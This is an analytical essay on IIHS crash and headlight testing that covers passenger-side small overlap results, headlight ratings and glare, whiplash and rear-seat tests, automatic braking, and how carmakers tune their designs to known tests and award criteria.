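By June 2016 IIHS was openly considering a passenger-side rating, and it published the first ratings in October 2017. It also required a good or acceptable passenger-side grade for the 2018 Top Safety Pick+ award. IIHS's *Ten out of 13 midsize cars earn good ratings in new passenger-side crash test* (2017) reports much better results than the 2016 study. Of 13 midsize cars with good driver's-side grades, ten were good on the passenger's side, the Volkswagen Jetta was acceptable, and the Chevrolet Malibu and Volkswagen Passat were marginal.

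None of the 13 had a poor or marginal structure. The main weakness was now the airbags, which protected the passenger's head inconsistently in five cars. In the Malibu and the Passat, the dummy's head slid off the front airbag and touched the dashboard. Mueller thought some makers had been paying attention to the 2016 study, because many of the cars had improved passenger airbags that seemed designed for the new IIHS test and an angled test the government was considering.

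The 2017 group was midsize cars and the 2016 group was small SUVs, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the warning. Some cars were also still weaker on the passenger's side. The Mazda 6's lower hinge pillar was pushed in 9 inches (23 cm) on the passenger's side and 5 inches (13 cm) on the driver's, yet the car earned a good overall grade because its belts and airbags worked well. A buyer who looked only at the overall grades would have thought its two sides were equally strong.

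Other classes had larger gaps. Ford had reinforced the driver's side of the Escape, a small SUV, from the 2017 model year. Autoblog (2018) reports that the passenger's side of the 2018 model was rated poor, with 10 inches (25 cm) of intrusion at the upper hinge pillar, compared with 5 inches (13 cm) on the driver's side. Five of the other six small SUVs in that group were rated good.

A poor passenger-side grade doesn't by itself show that a carmaker designed to the driver's-side test. When IIHS tested eight midsize SUVs later in 2018, it rated the Ford Explorer and Jeep Grand Cherokee poor (Gray, 2018). But the Explorer's structure had also done badly in the driver's-side test, where its overall grade was marginal (Leftlane News, 2018). Ford was already working on a replacement.

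Pickups were slowest to improve. By March 2019 IIHS had tested 11 of them on the passenger's side, and Automotive World lists three as good, two as acceptable, five as marginal and one as poor. By then most pickups had a good grade on the driver's side.

The gap closed within a few years. By March 2023, nearly every vehicle IIHS tested earned a good grade on both sides, and from 2024 the institute combined the two results into a single small overlap rating. Nobody has shown how many passengers' lives this saved. The IIHS study that found a 12% lower risk of death in cars rated good covered only drivers, because the passenger seat is often empty, which affects the death statistics.

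### A second fixed test or a random side

IIHS could also have dealt with one-sided designs by varying the side it tested, as it did for roof strength. Its roof strength test, which ran from 2009 to 2022, pressed a steel plate against one side of the roof. Under IIHS's *Crashworthiness Evaluation Roof Strength Test Protocol* (2022), engineers chose the side at random for most vehicles, but if a roof looked asymmetrical, they chose the side they expected to be weaker. The 2009 version had the same rule, so IIHS already knew how to discourage one-sided designs when it introduced a small overlap test for the driver's side alone. In 2015 Rader said the institute was considering a random side for that test as well.

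A random side needs only one crash per model, half as many as testing both sides. Its weakness is that a carmaker that strengthens one side has an even chance of getting away with it. If the maker does this with *n* models, and IIHS picks the side separately for each, the chance that none of them is caught is

(1/2)ⁿ

which is about 3% for five models. So the method is good at exposing a carmaker's habits and much less good at informing someone who wants to buy a particular car. It also deters less. Suppose that a maker saves *c* by leaving one side weak and loses *L* if a bad grade results. With a random side, cutting the corner pays whenever *c* is more than *L*/2. When IIHS tests both sides, it pays only if *c* is more than *L*.

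The rule about asymmetrical roofs would have helped only partly. Engineers looking for the weaker side would have picked the passenger's side of the RAV4 and the Rogue, but they would have had no basis for choosing a side of the Forester or the CX-5.

Choosing the tested side at random also works better for a roof test than for a small overlap test. The roof grade depends on one number, the peak force divided by the car's weight, which means the same thing on either side. A small overlap grade depends on airbags, belts and a dummy's movements, which differ between the two seats. If the side had been random, some models' grades would have described the driver's protection and others the passenger's, so buyers could not have compared them. About half the models would also have had no test of the driver's seat, which is always occupied.

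In the end IIHS chose a second fixed test, and it now crashes each model once on each side. NHTSA's legal standard for roofs also tests both sides, but it requires a single vehicle to withstand the force on one side and then on the other. IIHS needs two cars because a small overlap crash, unlike pressing on a roof, wrecks the whole car.

To keep costs down, IIHS lets carmakers run some of the passenger-side tests themselves. If a model already has a good driver's-side grade, its maker can submit film and data from a crash that follows the IIHS protocol. IIHS then assigns the grade and occasionally runs audit tests. For example, the Hyundai Sonata's passenger-side grade for model years 2020 to 2026 is based on a test Hyundai ran. Carmakers have more control over the evidence in these tests than in ordinary IIHS tests, so the reliability of the grades depends on the audits.

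Carmakers also know exactly what to prepare for in a second fixed test. The passenger-side test stopped them from neglecting the right front corner, but gave them no new reason to protect people in the back seat or in a crash at a different angle. Choosing the side at random would have had the same limitation, because carmakers would still have known both possibilities. To discourage tuning more broadly, a rating body has to vary more than the side, as Euro NCAP began to do in 2026.

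### Ranking carmakers by tests they had not prepared for

Luu used the small overlap results to ask which carmakers protect people when no rating requires it. Luu looked at how existing models scored when IIHS added the driver's-side test and then the passenger-side test, leaving out models introduced much later because their makers could have designed them for the new test. Volvo did best, followed by Mercedes and BMW. Luu concluded that almost all the other carmakers had been designing for test scores instead of overall safety.

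Every Volvo that Luu examined earned a good grade in both small overlap tests and in the roof test, and only one needed a change, to make its side airbag deploy. But Volvo was running its own small overlap crashes before IIHS did, as Luu acknowledges. The result is evidence that Volvo tested more kinds of crash than IIHS did, but it doesn't show whether its cars would do well in a crash that Volvo had never tried.

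Luu's claim that every carmaker except Volvo did poorly at first goes too far. IIHS tested 18 family cars in December 2012, and *Honda Shines, Toyota Falls in Latest IIHS Crash Tests* (2012) lists the Honda Accord and Suzuki Kizashi as good and 11 others as acceptable. Honda might have designed the Accord with the new test in mind, but Suzuki had little reason to rework the Kizashi, which was close to the end of its production. The IIHS figure for small overlap crashes was 25% of serious injuries and deaths in frontal crashes of well-rated cars, not 25% of vehicle deaths, as Luu writes.

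Mercedes and BMW rank high because of how they did after the first driver's-side tests. Both unmodified BMWs in Luu's data were marginal in the driver's-side test, as was the only unmodified Mercedes, the C-Class, which IIHS had rated poor in its first round. The two makers' modified cars scored good in that test, and all five BMWs and most of the Mercedes models scored good in the passenger-side test. At Toyota, by contrast, Luu found that the passenger's side generally scored about what the driver's side had scored before the company changed it. These results help show whether a maker applies a lesson beyond the tested side, but they don't measure how well it does without any warning.

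Records of real deaths do little to settle the ranking. Luu looked at three successive IIHS reports on driver deaths, each covering one or two Volvo models. Volvo was among the best in its class in the first, around the middle in the second and among the worst in the third. Death counts for a single model are too small to be stable, and these leave out passengers.

Later crash tests offer a better check, because Luu predicted that most carmakers other than Volvo would probably get mediocre or poor results if a rating body added another kind of crash. In 2021 IIHS introduced a more severe side test. In the first group of small SUVs, only the Mazda CX-5 was rated good, while the Volvo was rated acceptable. The CX-5 had been one of the lopsided cars in 2016.

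In December 2022 IIHS put a dummy in the back seat for its moderate overlap test. Of 15 small SUVs, only the Volvo XC40 and the Ford Escape protected that passenger well, according to IIHS's *New crash test spotlights lagging protection for rear passengers* (2022). The Autopian lists nine of the others as poor, including the Hyundai Tucson and the Honda CR-V, which had both performed fairly similarly on the left and right sides in 2016. IIHS's *Rear passenger protection falls short in most midsize SUVs* reports that four of 13 midsize SUVs were rated good in the same test, two Fords, a Subaru and a Tesla.

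Luu was right that most cars would do badly in a new kind of crash, but Luu's ranking of makers was a poor guide to which ones would. Ford, which Luu had placed well down the list, made three of the six vehicles in those two groups that earned a good grade for back-seat protection.

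## Headlights that met the legal standard but lit the road poorly

No official test covered small overlap crashes before 2012, but headlights had a mandatory test for decades before IIHS rated them. Every new car in the United States must meet Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 108, which aims to reduce crashes partly by "providing adequate illumination of the roadway", according to eCFR's *Standard No. 108; Lamps, reflective devices, and associated equipment*. In 2016, IIHS measured how far headlights lit an actual road and gave more than half of the systems its lowest grade.

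### What the federal standard measures

The standard regulates how brightly a lamp shines in particular directions. A technician mounts the lamp on a fixture in a laboratory and measures the light at set points in the beam. Points that help the driver see have a minimum intensity, and points where the light could dazzle other people have a maximum. CAPA (2015), which certifies replacement car parts, explains that the lamp must meet these limits when aimed with its own aiming device.

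IIHS engineer Matthew Brumbelow points out in *Lighting the way* (2021) that no requirement covers the lamp's aim once it is on a car. If the lamp fails at one of the test points during certification, the technician may adjust its angle and try again. The test points are also the same for every vehicle, however high its lamps sit. These requirements have stayed largely the same since 1968.

Simple geometry shows why aim and height matter so much. The upper edge of a low beam slopes slightly downwards, and on a flat road it meets the ground at a distance

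d = h / tan θ

where *h* is the height of the lamp and θ the angle of the slope. For a lamp 0.7 metres above the road and a slope of half a degree, *d* is about 80 metres. With a slope of one degree it is 40 metres. An error of half a degree at the factory can therefore halve the reach of a lamp that did perfectly well in the laboratory. If the lamp sits a metre above the road, as it might on a pickup, the half-degree beam reaches about 115 metres, but it also shines closer to the eyes of people in lower cars. Real beams have softer edges, so these distances are only a guide.

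Buyers had one other source of information, Consumer Reports, which had rated headlights since 2004. But its testers centre the aim of every lamp first, so their scores reflect how a headlight can perform after an adjustment that most owners never make.

### The test on the track

IIHS tests the whole car after dark on its track in Virginia. Its *Headlight Test and Rating Protocol* specifies five approaches: a straight road, left and right curves with a radius of 150 metres, and gentler left and right curves with a radius of 250 metres. The car travels at 40 to 50 mph (64 to 80 km/h). Brumbelow used records of real night crashes to choose the curves and decide how much each part counts.

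Sensors beside the road measure how far ahead of the car the headlights provide 5 lux of light, 25 cm above the ground. A full moon on a clear night gives about 1 lux. Three lux is usually enough to see an object that contrasts little with its background, but engineers use 5 lux because they can measure it more accurately. They also measure how much light from the low beams reaches the eyes of an oncoming driver. Each measuring point has three sensors, one above another, so that the engineers can correct for the car's nose rising and dipping as it moves.

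The engineers leave the lamps aimed as they were when the car arrived from the dealer, because few owners ever adjust them and some carmakers advise against it. In IIHS's *New ratings show most headlights need improvement* (2016), Brumbelow said, "Many headlight problems could be fixed with better aim," but thought aiming them was the manufacturer's job.

IIHS gives a car demerits if its lights fall short of a target distance or produce too much glare. The targets range from nearly 200 feet (60 metres) for low beams on a sharp curve to nearly 500 feet (150 metres) for high beams on the straight. A car with ten demerits or fewer is rated good, and one with more than 30 is rated poor. Low beams count for more because drivers rarely use their high beams. Researchers watched about 3,200 vehicles near Ann Arbor, Michigan, that were far enough from other traffic to use high beams, and only 18%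 had them on. IIHS therefore gives extra credit for high-beam assist, which uses a camera to switch between the beams automatically.

### One good system out of 82

IIHS published its first headlight ratings in March 2016, for 82 systems available on 31 midsize cars. It rated one system good and 44 poor. With the best headlights available for each car, only the Toyota Prius v rated good, while 11 cars rated acceptable, nine marginal and ten poor. All of the cars met the federal standard, according to Gardner Web's *Midsize Cars Fail to Light the Way in IIHS Headlight Tests*.

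The worst headlights were the halogen ones on the BMW 3 Series. Their low beams lit the right side of a straight road for only about 130 feet (40 metres), so a driver would have to go 35 mph or slower to stop in time for an obstacle. The Cadillac ATS, Kia Optima and Mercedes-Benz C-Class also earned poor ratings, even with newer headlights that swivel into curves. The Optima's swivelling headlights helped its driver see better than its fixed ones did, but they produced excessive glare on all five approaches.

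The rating of a single model could depend heavily on its trim, the equipment level that the buyer chose:

| Model | With halogen lamps | With LED lamps |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 Toyota Prius v | Poor | Good |
| 2018 Hyundai Kona | Poor | Good |
| 2016 BMW 3 Series | Poor | Marginal |
| 2016 Honda Accord sedan | Acceptable | Marginal |

To get the good headlights on the Prius v, a buyer had to choose the most expensive trim and add an options package. On a straight road, a driver with those lamps could see an obstacle in time to stop from 70 mph, while one with the halogen lamps would have to drive 20 mph slower to stop in time. The Kona's good headlights likewise came only on its Limited and Ultimate trims.

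Paying for the newest lights didn't guarantee better ones. The Accord's basic lamps, for example, beat its LEDs. The type of lamp later became a somewhat better guide. By June 2021 no car with halogen low beams had ever earned a good rating, but 77% of the systems with LED low beams hadn't earned one either, so buyers still had to check the rating.

### How carmakers responded

Some makers' first response made their headlights worse. Under the original scoring, a car that exceeded the glare limit on any approach, even slightly, could not rate better than marginal. Within months of the rule's introduction, IIHS (2016) found that some companies were aiming their lamps low to stay safely under the limit, which shortened the driver's view.

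That autumn, IIHS replaced the cutoff with demerits that grow with the amount of glare and the number of approaches affected. A car with excellent visibility no longer lost its good rating for slightly too much glare on one curve, but severe glare could now bring a poor rating by itself. The engineers could apply the new formula to cars they had already measured, and it changed a few published ratings. Correcting a formula is much quicker than developing a new crash test, and this correction removed most of the reason to aim headlights low.

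IIHS added headlights to its award criteria for 2017, but a carmaker could meet the requirement with an optional system that few customers bought. From 2020, a model could win the Top Safety Pick+ award only if every trim came with good or acceptable headlights. Of the 185 models that IIHS tested for 2020, 85 were available with good headlights, but only eight had them on every trim.

By December 2020, at least ten manufacturers had dropped or modified their weaker headlights for 2021, according to IIHS (2020). As a result, ten models, including the Honda Accord and Toyota Highlander, moved up to the higher award. The Subaru Ascent and Volvo XC40 had each come with either good or poor headlights in 2020, but every 2021 version had good ones. In many cases the maker had already developed the better headlights and only had to stop selling the worse ones. Dropping them may have made the cheapest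 versions more expensive, but it protected buyers who didn't know headlights were rated.

*Headlights* (Brumbelow) reports that 46% of the systems tested for model year 2026 were good and 17% were marginal or poor. A year earlier, about 51% were good. A different mix of models could explain the drop, but a decade after the first ratings the test is still far from saturated. The awards may be part of the reason, since a carmaker that already has acceptable headlights on every trim gains little from improving them further.

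### The link with night crashes

Brumbelow's 2021 study, published in a journal as *Light where it matters* (2022), examined whether drivers with better-rated headlights crashed less at night. It used police records of 101,823 single-vehicle crashes in 11 states, 43,659 of them at night. The cars had 312 different headlight systems and had travelled an estimated 144 billion miles. Brumbelow regraded each system on visibility alone, because glare from a car's own headlights is irrelevant when no other vehicle is involved.

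The main difficulty was that people who buy cars with good headlights may differ from other drivers. Brumbelow used daytime crashes to allow for this, since headlights should make little difference in daylight. Apart from adjustments for the state, the type of vehicle, the driver's age and sex, and standard crash-avoidance equipment, the comparison comes down to

R = (N₁ / N₀) / (D₁ / D₀)

where N₁ and N₀ are the night crash rates per mile for cars with better and worse headlights, and D₁ and D₀ are their daytime rates. Suppose cars with better headlights crash 30% less at night but also 10% less by day. Then R is 0.70/0.90, or about 0.78, and the headlights get credit for a reduction of 22%.

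After correcting for daytime crashes, a headlight score with ten fewer demerits, about one step in the ratings, was associated with a 4.6% lower rate of night crashes (95% confidence interval 2.1% to 7.0%). Cars with ten fewer demerits also had 7.4% fewer crashes by day, so without the correction, the estimated reduction in night crashes from better headlights would have been nearly 12%.

Marginal headlights were associated with 10% fewer night crashes than poor ones, acceptable headlights with 15% fewer and good headlights with 19% fewer. The 19% is the figure IIHS quotes most prominently, but it is the weakest of the three. Cars whose headlights gave good visibility accounted for only 1.6% of the crashes, and the confidence interval runs from 38% fewer crashes to 6% more. The widely quoted 23% reduction in pedestrian crashes is even less certain, with an interval from 59% fewer to 45% more.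 The 24% reduction in crashes where the vehicle had to be towed is a stronger result, because its interval excludes zero.

The steady improvement from poor-rated to good-rated headlights makes a real benefit likely. Its size is less clear, partly because the mileage records don't separate day from night. The study understates the benefit if people with better headlights drive more at night, which Brumbelow thinks is possible, and overstates it if they drive less at night.

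The results also exposed a fault in the IIHS scoring. Better lighting on curves had the strongest link with fewer crashes. About 10 metres more high-beam reach on curves was associated with a 10% lower rate of night crashes, but it reduced a car's demerits by only two. A carmaker designing only for the score would have put too much effort into low beams on straight roads. Measuring light on the road was better than measuring it in a laboratory, but IIHS still needed crash data to find out which parts of the road mattered most.

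### Did the ratings cause more glare?

Many drivers complain that modern headlights blind them. Reuters' *US agency to rewrite rules to address vehicle headlight glare* (2026) reports that complaints have increased, and points to bright LEDs and the growing number of tall trucks and SUVs. Some critics also blame IIHS. An Autoblog article excerpted in Slashdot's *How Bright Headlights Escaped Regulation* argues that manufacturers want as much light as possible to score well in the IIHS test.

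The deductions for glare weaken this argument, because a maker can't raise its score just by adding light in every direction. In IIHS tests, 21% of the headlight systems on 2017 models produced excessive glare, compared with 3% on 2025 models and 5% on 2026 models. These figures cover new cars with their headlights aimed as they were at the dealer, so they leave out older cars, lamps that have slipped out of position, high beams that drivers forget to dip, and LED bulbs that owners install. NHTSA generally leaves such modifications to the states, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Foggy State of Regulating Headlight Brightness* (2026).

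Brumbelow searched about 24 million crash records from 11 states where police can list glare as a factor, to see whether glare was causing more crashes (IIHS, *Headlight complaints abound, but glare-related crashes haven’t increased*, October 2025). From 2015 to 2023, police listed glare in only one or two of every thousand night crashes. The rate was highest in 2015, before the first headlight ratings, and didn't rise as headlights improved. Brumbelow extended the data to 2024 in *Headlight glare in police-reported crash data* (2026) and found much the same.

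Police reports probably miss many glare-related crashes. In most of these crashes, the dazzled driver runs off the road and the other car drives on, so nobody can look up its headlight rating. An officer may never hear about the glare, particularly if the driver dies. But even if police recorded only one case in ten, glare would contribute to just 1% or 2% of night crashes, while headlights rated acceptable are associated with 15% fewer single-vehicle night crashes than those rated poor. On this evidence, extra glare is unlikely to have cancelled out the benefit of better visibility.

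Crash statistics are a much weaker guide to whether night driving has become more unpleasant. Mark Baker, who runs a campaign against bright headlights, writes in *Ban Blinding Headlights! Autoblog Article* (2026) that glare tires people and makes some of them give up driving at night. If Baker is right, some of the worst-affected drivers no longer appear in the statistics on night crashes. Brumbelow found that drivers over 70, who often avoid night driving, seem to be the most affected. IIHS accepts that glare below its limits can bother people. To measure this harm, researchers would need surveys and travel records as well as crash reports.

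### Changing the limit or the measurement

Raising the minimum brightness in NHTSA's standard would probably not have helped much. On the figures above, a lamp 0.7 metres high whose beam slopes down by one degree lights the road for only about 40 metres, however bright it is, and a brighter lamp aimed too high dazzles people more. Among the low beams IIHS tested that had no glare problem, the distance lit on the right side of a straight road ranged from 38 to 141 metres. At 80 km/h, a driver covers the shorter distance in 1.7 seconds and the longer one in 6.3. All of these cars met the same standard, which suggests that the standard measured the wrong quantity.

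IIHS measured how well headlights lit the road, which is what drivers need and depends on the lamp, its height, its aim and the movement of the car. A carmaker could improve whichever of these was cheapest. Nobody has tried attaching the same awards to a stricter laboratory limit, so the comparison between the two approaches rests partly on reasoning. But the Accord's halogen lamps beat its LEDs, which could hardly have happened if better equipment were all that mattered.

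The laboratory test is still a sensible way to reject bad lamps. The federal standard also covers replacement lamps, and a regulator has to be able to check those without having every car they might fit. The mistake was to treat a pass as evidence that the finished car would light the road well.

The same choice has now come up over glare. In March 2026 Representative Marie Gluesenkamp Perez introduced the *Limiting Intense Glare for Highway and Two-lane Safety Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), which would require a maximum brightness for low beams. That month MEMA (2026), a trade association of vehicle suppliers, asked NHTSA for performance-based headlight standards for both visibility and glare. In October NHTSA announced that it would rewrite Standard 108 with the help of a committee of up to 18 outside members. It also plans to study how the height and aim of headlights affect what drivers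 can see (NHTSA, *Trump’s Transportation Department Moves to Modernize Outdated Vehicle Lighting Standards*).

The rewrite could also make it easier to sell adaptive driving beams, which keep the high beams on but dim the part that would hit another vehicle. They have been common in Europe for more than a decade. NHTSA legalised them in 2022, but Brumbelow told Bomey (2026), in *U.S. moves to modernize headlight standards*, that most existing systems still don't meet the American requirements. These beams can reduce glare without shortening the driver's view. A cap on brightness alone wouldn't fix a lamp that stays within the limit but points at oncoming drivers' eyes.

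## IIHS tests retired or rebuilt after nearly every car passed

The headlight ratings still separated good systems from bad ones after ten years, but by 2022 several other IIHS tests no longer did. That year the institute dropped its tests of roof strength and head restraints because nearly every new car earned a good rating in them. It also dropped its low-speed test of automatic braking and rebuilt the moderate overlap test around a second dummy.

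Dropping a test that nearly every car passes takes little effort, and it is safe if something else keeps carmakers from making their cars less protective again. It isn't clear that anything does this for roofs. A good rating required a roof to withstand four times the car's weight. Schumacher and colleagues write that the updated federal rules came close to this, but elsewhere they put the federal minimum in the low part of the marginal range. If the second statement is right, a carmaker could now build a much weaker roof without lowering the car's ratings.

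### Whiplash

Neck sprains and strains are the injuries Americans report most often in car insurance claims. They typically occur when a car is hit from behind, because the seat pushes the torso forward while the head lags. According to *Virtual testing will help us chart a new course in neck injury prevention* (Edwards, 2023), IIHS first tackled the problem in 1995 by measuring only the position of the head restraint, which had to reach at least the head's centre of gravity and sit close behind the head. In the first year, 3% of restraints earned a good grade and 82% a poor one.

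A well-placed head restraint can still fail if the seatback is too stiff, so IIHS added a sled test in 2004. Engineers fixed the seat to a sled, belted in a dummy with a flexible spine and accelerated the sled in one short pulse. The seat's speed changed by 10 mph (16 km/h), as it would in a stationary car hit from behind at 20 mph by a car of equal weight. In real crashes, injury rates were 15% lower in vehicles with good ratings than in those with poor ones, and injuries lasting three months or more were 35% less common.

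By 2022 the grades had become useless for comparing seats, even though insurance claims still varied widely between models with good ratings. To find out whether a different test could identify the better seats, IIHS engineers tested seats from 36 late-model vehicles at three speeds and looked for measurements that correlated with the claims (IIHS, 2026).

Edwards and Brumbelow (2023), in *Relationship of whiplash injury metrics and crash pulse severity to injury claim rates*, analysed 50 such sled tests, with speed changes of 16, 20 and 24 km/h. They compared the results with

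injury claims from rear impacts / property damage claims

The denominator stands in for the number of crashes, so a model doesn't look dangerous merely because other cars hit it often. After adjustment for vehicle class, three measurements were associated with higher claim rates: the acceleration of the vertebra at the base of the neck, the time before the head reached the restraint, and an index of the load on the neck. All three came from the 24 km/h pulse, which showed differences between seats that had looked equally good in the old test at 16 km/h.

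The statistical evidence is weaker than this result suggests. Edwards and Brumbelow put six measurements into their models, and the three that stood out had *p*-values of 0.004, 0.01 and 0.04. A strict correction for testing six measurements would require a value below 0.05/6, or about 0.008, and only the neck-load index meets that. A better check will be whether new cars with good ratings have fewer injury claims, but it is too early to know. At the launch Edwards said, "We don't yet fully understand the mechanisms that cause whiplash injuries."

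The new test uses both 16 and 24 km/h. IIHS's *Whiplash Prevention Evaluation Rating Guidelines* (2026) set limits for six measurements at each speed, including the three above. The neck-load index shows how such a measurement works:

Nkm = F/845 + M/M₀

*F* is the force pushing the head forwards or backwards relative to the neck, in newtons, and *M* is the bending moment, in newton-metres. *M*₀ is 47.5 if the head tips back and 88.1 if the chin drops, so the same moment raises the index more when the head tips back. With a force of 169 newtons and a moment of 9.5 newton-metres, the index is 0.40 if the head tips back, which adds one demerit at the higher speed. If the chin drops, the index is 0.31, which adds none.

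A seat can collect up to 18 demerits. It earns a good rating with three or fewer and a poor one with ten or more. IIHS made these limits lenient because it plans to add more kinds of rear impact and doesn't want carmakers to "suboptimize for the current two assessments". A carmaker that had to perfect every measurement at two known speeds would have more reason to neglect the speeds in between.

In January 2026 IIHS published ratings for 18 small SUVs. Four were good, nine acceptable, two marginal and three poor. Among the poor ones, the Hyundai Tucson's head restraint pushed the dummy's chin towards its chest, the Mazda CX-50's let the head slide backwards and up, and the Ford Bronco Sport's took a long time to touch the head.

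The test still covers only front seats and uses a dummy modelled on an average man, although women are more likely to suffer neck injuries. IIHS hopes to cover more body types and sitting positions with computer simulations. Carmakers can already submit simulated results for the two current pulses, and IIHS audits them with its own tests. If the results are close enough, IIHS averages them, so a slightly optimistic simulation can help a car's rating. For example, if a carmaker reports a neck-base acceleration of 13 g at the higher speed and IIHS measures 15 g, the difference is within the permitted 3 g. The average of 14 g brings no demerit, while 15 g alone would have.

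### The back seat

IIHS justified its second dummy by citing a finding that, in vehicles from model year 2007 onwards, belted people in the back had a 46% higher risk of fatal injury than belted people in front. Durbin, Jermakian and colleagues (2015) calculated this figure in *Rear seat safety* by combining records of deaths with estimates of how many people had been in crashes between 2007 and 2012.

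A ratio like this can rise while both seats get safer. Suppose that, in the same number of crashes, deaths in the front fall from 100 to 50 and deaths in the back fall from 90 to 73. The risk in the back has fallen by about a fifth, but it has gone from 10% lower than in the front to 46% higher. IIHS (2024) attributes the rise to better airbags and belts in the front and says the second row has not become less safe.

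Durbin and colleagues' other results support that account. Belted people in the back had their lowest risk of serious injury, 0.3%, in the newest group of cars. But *Protection of Rear Seat Occupants in Frontal Crashes* (Sahraei, Soudbakhsh and Digges, 2009), which studied older crashes, found that belted people in the back had a higher risk of injury in later model years. One possible reason is that stiffer cars stop more abruptly, which puts more load on a simple belt. Back seats may therefore have become less safe for a time, but the 46% figure can't show that, and the evidence from the newest cars suggests they became safer.

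The average also combines age groups with very different results. Across all the cars that Durbin and colleagues studied, children up to age eight were much safer in the back. Those aged 9 to 12 had an 83% higher risk of death in the back than in the front, with a confidence interval from 18% to 184%. The study found no evidence of a difference for ages 13 to 54, so it doesn't support the claim in WBHM's *Back seats aren't as safe as they should be* that the back seat is riskier for belted teenagers.

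The 46% also isn't limited to frontal crashes. A more direct reason for a frontal test was IIHS's own study of serious frontal crashes, in which back-seat passengers were often hurt worse than the people in front. Many had chest injuries, which the belt itself could cause. Front belts usually have a pretensioner, which tightens the belt as the crash begins, and a force limiter, which then lets out some webbing to protect the ribs. In 2022 fewer than half of new vehicles had such belts in the back.

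The rebuilt test keeps the old speed, overlap and barrier but adds a dummy behind the driver, the size of a small woman or a 12-year-old. Engineers check the dummy's injury readings, whether its head comes too close to the front seat, and whether it slides under the lap belt, which can injure the abdomen.

IIHS reported that all 15 small SUVs in the first group rated good by the old criteria, but only two rated good and nine rated poor once the back-seat dummy was included. This resembles the one-sided designs of 2016, since carmakers had put their best belts in the seats where official dummies sat. They had a reason to give the front priority, because only about 12% of the people in the crashes that Durbin and colleagues studied were in the back. But the equipment missing from the back seats was already standard in the front.

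One of the two good grades, the Ford Escape's, applies only to vehicles built after May 2022, when Ford adjusted the rear belts. That was seven months before the results came out, so the grade may partly reflect preparation for the test.

IIHS launched the test before its scoring was ready. A sensor inside the dummy measures how far the belt compresses the chest, but it reads too low if the belt lies high above it. For the first year, IIHS capped the chest rating of any car whose belt went above a certain height. In 2024 it introduced a formula that corrects the reading for the belt's position, which raised five vehicles' ratings and lowered eight. The Toyota RAV4 fell from acceptable to marginal, and the Subaru Ascent, one of the few midsize SUVs rated good, fell to acceptable. IIHS had told carmakers about most of this change in advance, and said that starting early gave them a reason to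 improve a year sooner. It also meant that some buyers in 2023 relied on grades that were too generous.

Carmakers could fix the rear seat belts fairly quickly. The Hyundai Sonata was rated poor in 2023, entirely because of the back seat. Hyundai added pretensioners and force limiters, and the 2025 model was rated good. About 60% of the 2025 models that IIHS tested were rated good or acceptable, according to Autobody News' *Tougher IIHS Criteria Slash 2025 Safety Award Winners*. Some models also need a new seat shape, which takes longer. There aren't yet enough years of crash data to estimate how many lives the rebuilt test has saved.

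### Automatic braking

The old braking test used only a passenger car as its target, at fairly low speeds. In 2024, IIHS introduced a replacement that is run at 50, 60 and 70 km/h (31, 37 and 43 mph) and adds a motorcycle and a semitrailer as targets.

The higher speeds demand much more from the system. A car that brakes with deceleration *a* from speed *v* needs a distance of

d = v² / 2a

to stop. At a hard 9 m/s², that is about 11 metres from 50 km/h and 21 metres from 70 km/h. To avoid a crash entirely at the higher speed, the system must recognise the target and begin full braking from about twice as far away. The new targets matter for a different reason. A system that its engineers have developed around the back of a car may not recognise a narrow motorcycle or the high rear of a trailer equally well.

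Carmakers found this test easier than the one for the back seat. More than 70% of 85 models from 2025 earned a good or acceptable rating, according to IIHS (2026), and so did more than 77% of the 2026 models it had tested by March. This rise of about seven points is weak evidence for the fast progress IIHS describes, because the two groups contained different models. The Mazda CX-5 is a clearer example, since its rating rose from poor for the 2025 model to good for the redesigned 2026 model. With so many models already in the top two grades, this test may saturate much sooner than the back-seat test.

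### From a new test to a condition for an award

IIHS adds new tests to its award criteria in stages, as it did with the small overlap test. It first publishes the results, later makes the test a condition of the award, and may then raise the required grade.

| Test | Introduced | First condition for these awards | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate overlap with a back-seat dummy | 2022 | By 2025: acceptable for Top Safety Pick, good for Top Safety Pick+ | 2026: good for both |
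| Automatic braking at higher speeds | 2024 | 2026: acceptable for Top Safety Pick+ | Not announced |
| Whiplash at two speeds | 2026 | Planned by February 2028 | Not announced |

The date for the whiplash test comes from an IIHS presentation to a United Nations working group, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *IIHS whiplash prevention test and virtual testing*.

The number of IIHS award winners fell from 71 in early 2024 to 48 a year later, under stricter back-seat requirements. By March 2026 it had risen to 63, even though both awards now required a good back-seat grade and the higher one also required success in the new braking test. The counts depend partly on which models IIHS had tested by each date, but a rise under stricter rules suggests that many cars had improved.

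The Hyundai Tucson and Honda HR-V were both rated poor in the first back-seat results, but versions of both won Top Safety Pick+ in March 2026. IIHS's *Four more models take home Top Safety Pick+ awards* (2026) adds the CX-5, another of the nine models first rated poor. Families buy minivans to carry children, but no minivan won an award in 2025 or by March 2026, mainly because of poor back-seat protection.

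The delay also means that buyers who look only at the award can miss a known weakness. Two of the three small SUVs with poor whiplash ratings in January 2026, the Tucson and the CX-50, won the top award in March.

Duong and Scott (2025), in *Do Weight-Neutral Safety Ratings Curb the Vehicle Arms Race?*, used Texas registrations of new vehicles from 2014 to 2019 to estimate what an award is worth to a carmaker. Cars that win may also be better in other ways, so simply comparing winners and losers would mislead. But the award criteria change yearly, and the same test grades can win one year and lose another. Duong and Scott therefore held the grades constant and measured how sales changed with the award alone.

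An IIHS award raised demand for a model by about 11%, enough to lift a typical market share from 0.6% to nearly 0.67%. By the same estimate, losing one would cut sales by about 10%. Part of the effect probably comes from advertising, because makers and dealers promote their winners, but that hardly weakens the incentive to win. Because awards affect sales, IIHS can put pressure on carmakers by changing the award requirements, without running any new crash tests.

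Carmakers also see the rules in advance. IIHS published draft changes to the whiplash test in June 2026 and invited comments before finalizing them, according to its *Future test programs and supplemental information*. The revisions corrected errors and responded to earlier feedback from the industry. Sharing drafts improves the procedures and gives engineers time to act, but it also gives them every detail they would need to tune their designs to the test.

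### What the new tests cost

Schumacher and colleagues estimate that the older IIHS tests produced benefits of $538 billion, nearly 900 times the $600 million that insurers have paid to fund the institute and its data affiliate. The comparison leaves out what carmakers spent on redesigning and building the cars. If the tests had added $200 to the cost of each of 300 million vehicles, the total would be $60 billion, and the ratio would drop from about 900 to about nine. The programme would still look like an excellent investment if the estimate of lives saved is roughly right, but readers can learn very little from the published ratio about the cost of changing a test.

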